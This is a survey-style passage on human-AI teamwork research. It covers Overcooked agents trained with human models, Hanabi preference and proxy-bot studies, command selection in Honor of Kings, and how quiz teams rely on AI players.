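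Researchers tested whether training with a model of human play makes an agent a better teammate. They used a simplified version of Overcooked in which the only dish is a three-onion soup worth 20 points. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the recordings, then trained an agent to cook with this imitator. A second imitator, trained on the other half, served as a test partner. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the test partner than the self-play agents did.

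Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent, trained through self-play, in a population of agents, or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant. In some cases, people scored higher with it than with each other.

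The self-play agents made mistakes when they relied on wrong expectations about their partners. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and when a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a delivery from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected traffic to go one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter path when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

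The differences were smaller with real people than with the imitator. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. The person may therefore have done all the adapting even when the team's score is decent.

It is also unclear how much the human recordings helped. An imitator behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so it may have helped just by exposing its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training, which should also make agents more robust, had the same problems as self-play. But it became more plausible when Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents, after practising from unusual starting points without any human data, cooperated much better with unfamiliar agents in some of the same kitchens.

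### Equal scores and unequal preferences in Hanabi

In Hanabi, people can prefer one agent to another even when both lead to similar scores. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The players didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied.

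Scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play, although a study of this size could miss a small difference. But when people compared the two agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, skill and reliability. The 19 more experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play, while the ten novices rated the two agents similarly.

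One player complained that when given information, the Other-Play agent "just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload with this agent because they had given up on working with it. A player who stops giving hints to an agent that ignores them may be judging it correctly, so giving up isn't necessarily under-reliance. Other-Play is designed for partners that have also trained for zero-shot coordination, which people have not done.

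A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and earned a dollar for every point in their average score. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between score and people's ratings of the agent's teamwork was only 0.20, even though the payment gave them good reason to value a high-scoring partner. Score therefore accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with unrelated agents did not correlate significantly with its rating.

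Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike agents just because they are learned. SmartBot and Other-Play got comparable ratings this time. The difference from 2021 might be because the players then tended to be experienced, and the experienced ones were the harshest on Other-Play.

People also had a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the agent's plays that they marked, 43% used cards that hints had already shown to be unplayable, and 13% of the marked discards were cards already known to be playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that if discards of known playable cards became one percentage point more common, the teamwork rating would fall by nine points on a scale that goes up to 35. This estimate goes beyond their data, because the non-random agents' rates of such discards differed by only about half a percentage point.

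The result of a game may also affect how much people trust an agent. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won with an AI teammate gave it an average trust score of 3.36, compared with 2.44 among those who lost or drew. The study covered only 21 games and the scores varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, people may lose trust in a dependable teammate after an unlucky defeat.

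### Commands that an agent can ignore

In Honor of Kings, a mobile game in which two teams of five heroes fight, players can propose plans by dragging signals onto a map. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used these signals to let people and agents exchange short commands. Each command specifies a place, an action and a time limit, as in "come and kill the dragon". The Tencent researchers divided the map into 144 squares and set the limit at 20 seconds because people completed about 80% of their plans in that time.

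Training had three steps. One network learned from human games what commands people give, so that agents could propose similar ones. Another learned to carry out a command without lowering the team's chance of winning. A third, the selector, learned to estimate the return from following each available command. In that estimate, rewards earned after reaching the place named in the command count double. Each agent follows the command with the highest estimate, which may be its own.

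Gao and colleagues compared these selective agents with agents that ignored everyone else's commands and agents that picked a command at random. They recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, and didn't tell them which type of agent they were playing with. The opponents were always five agents that ignored commands. The table shows the share of games each mixed team won.

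| Team | Agents ignore commands | Agents follow at random | Agents select commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Agents that followed commands at random did worse than agents that ignored them, so obedience alone doesn't make an agent a good teammate. Choosing which commands to follow raised the win rate in every type of team. Teams with more people won less often because the agents were stronger individual players than the people.

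The selective agents followed 73% of the commands from top-1% players and 61% of those from the other group. Top-1% players followed about 75% of each other's commands. They followed 79% of the selective agents' commands, but only 36% of those from agents that chose at random. For the other group, the figures were 73% and 41%. Players may have stopped taking advice from agents that behaved erratically.

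People also rated the selective agents highest, so score, preference and willingness to follow all moved in the same direction. But a response rate counts following a bad command the same as following a good one, so it doesn't measure whether either side relied on the other at the right times.

### Programs that stand in for people

Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge instead offers researchers the Hanabi bots that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on human games. Two of the bots are for two-player games and two are for three-player games.

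Imitation alone produced fragile players. When three imitators played together, they scored zero in about 71% of games, often because they lost all their lives after getting into situations missing from the recordings. To correct this, the self-play stage of the bots' training used the loss

L = (1 − λ)L_SP + λD(π_imitation, π_bot),

where L_SP is again the self-play loss, D measures how far the bot's choices have moved from the imitator's, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The three-player bots then scored zero in only 0.27% of games.

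The researchers used three tests to check whether the bots still played like people. The bots could work with the original imitators, although some games went very well and others failed completely. In recorded games not used in training, the two-player bots' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the imitators they came from. The bots also had similar habits to people. When a hint was possible, the two-player bots gave one 45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

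Dizdarević and colleagues keep the bots on their own server to stop researchers from fitting their agents to the test. Teams register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. They can train on 3,079 published human games. The table shows some of the first two-player results.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with an imitator of all the recorded players | 22.59 | 23 |
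| Off-belief learning, level four | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitator of the published games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of the published games only | 2.12 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues' approach, training with a model of human play, came close to the bots' own average of 22.76 when it used all the recordings. That version had an advantage because its training partner and the test bots came from the same data. With only the published games, the approach did worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human data. Other-Play's median was well above its mean because it had many very poor games among its good ones.

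People also rated off-belief learning higher than Other-Play, which is some evidence that the bots are useful for evaluating agents. But the recordings come from experienced players who share a set of conventions. The published games average 23.4 points and none scored below 13, so the bots may be poor substitutes for beginners. The bots can respond to unexpected moves within a game, but unlike the people in Carroll and colleagues' study, they don't learn a partner's habits from one game to the next.

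Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the bots, which they leave to future work. Chirra and colleagues, who used the bots to test their own agents, warn against treating their results as evidence that the agents would coordinate safely or effectively with people in real-world settings.

### When people misjudge an agent

Recent trials in Overcooked have collected more opinions from players, but opinions don't show whether people rely on the right agents. A player could rate an agent as consistent and still leave it too little of the work. In *CooT* (2025), people ranked agents by how well they cooperated. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds, with a different agent in each. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*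 (November 2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of agent. They rated how well each agent adapted, how consistent and human-like it was, and how often it got in the way or frustrated them.

The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring reliance itself. In it, 23 experienced quiz players formed teams with 16 AI systems built on language models. On some questions, any player, human or AI, could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong interruption lost 5 and barred the whole team from answering. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of a game.

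If nobody else would have answered, letting an AI interrupt pays when its chance p of being right satisfies

10p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

so the reliance threshold is one third. It is higher when a human teammate might have known the answer, or when the other team might profit from the mistake. The AIs were wrong in 29% of their interruptions and the people in 20%.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and that together these teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. But 73% of mutings came later than ideal, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Teams therefore over-relied on the AI more often than they under-relied on it, though the under-reliance lasted longer. Some of the late mutings were probably sensible, because a team has to hear an AI answer a few questions before it can judge the AI, just as a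 hero may need a trial attack to judge a teammate.

On other questions, the people first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores. Under-reliance was the more common error here. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. When the people were wrong and one AI agreed with them, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When people and an AI disagreed, the confidence scores were barely better than chance at indicating who was right.

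As teams practiced over the rounds, their share of wrong answers on these questions fell from 28% to 18%. They had time to read an explanation and discuss it, but a Dota 2 player has a second or two to decide whether to follow a bot into a fight, and finds out whether the bot was right only after committing.
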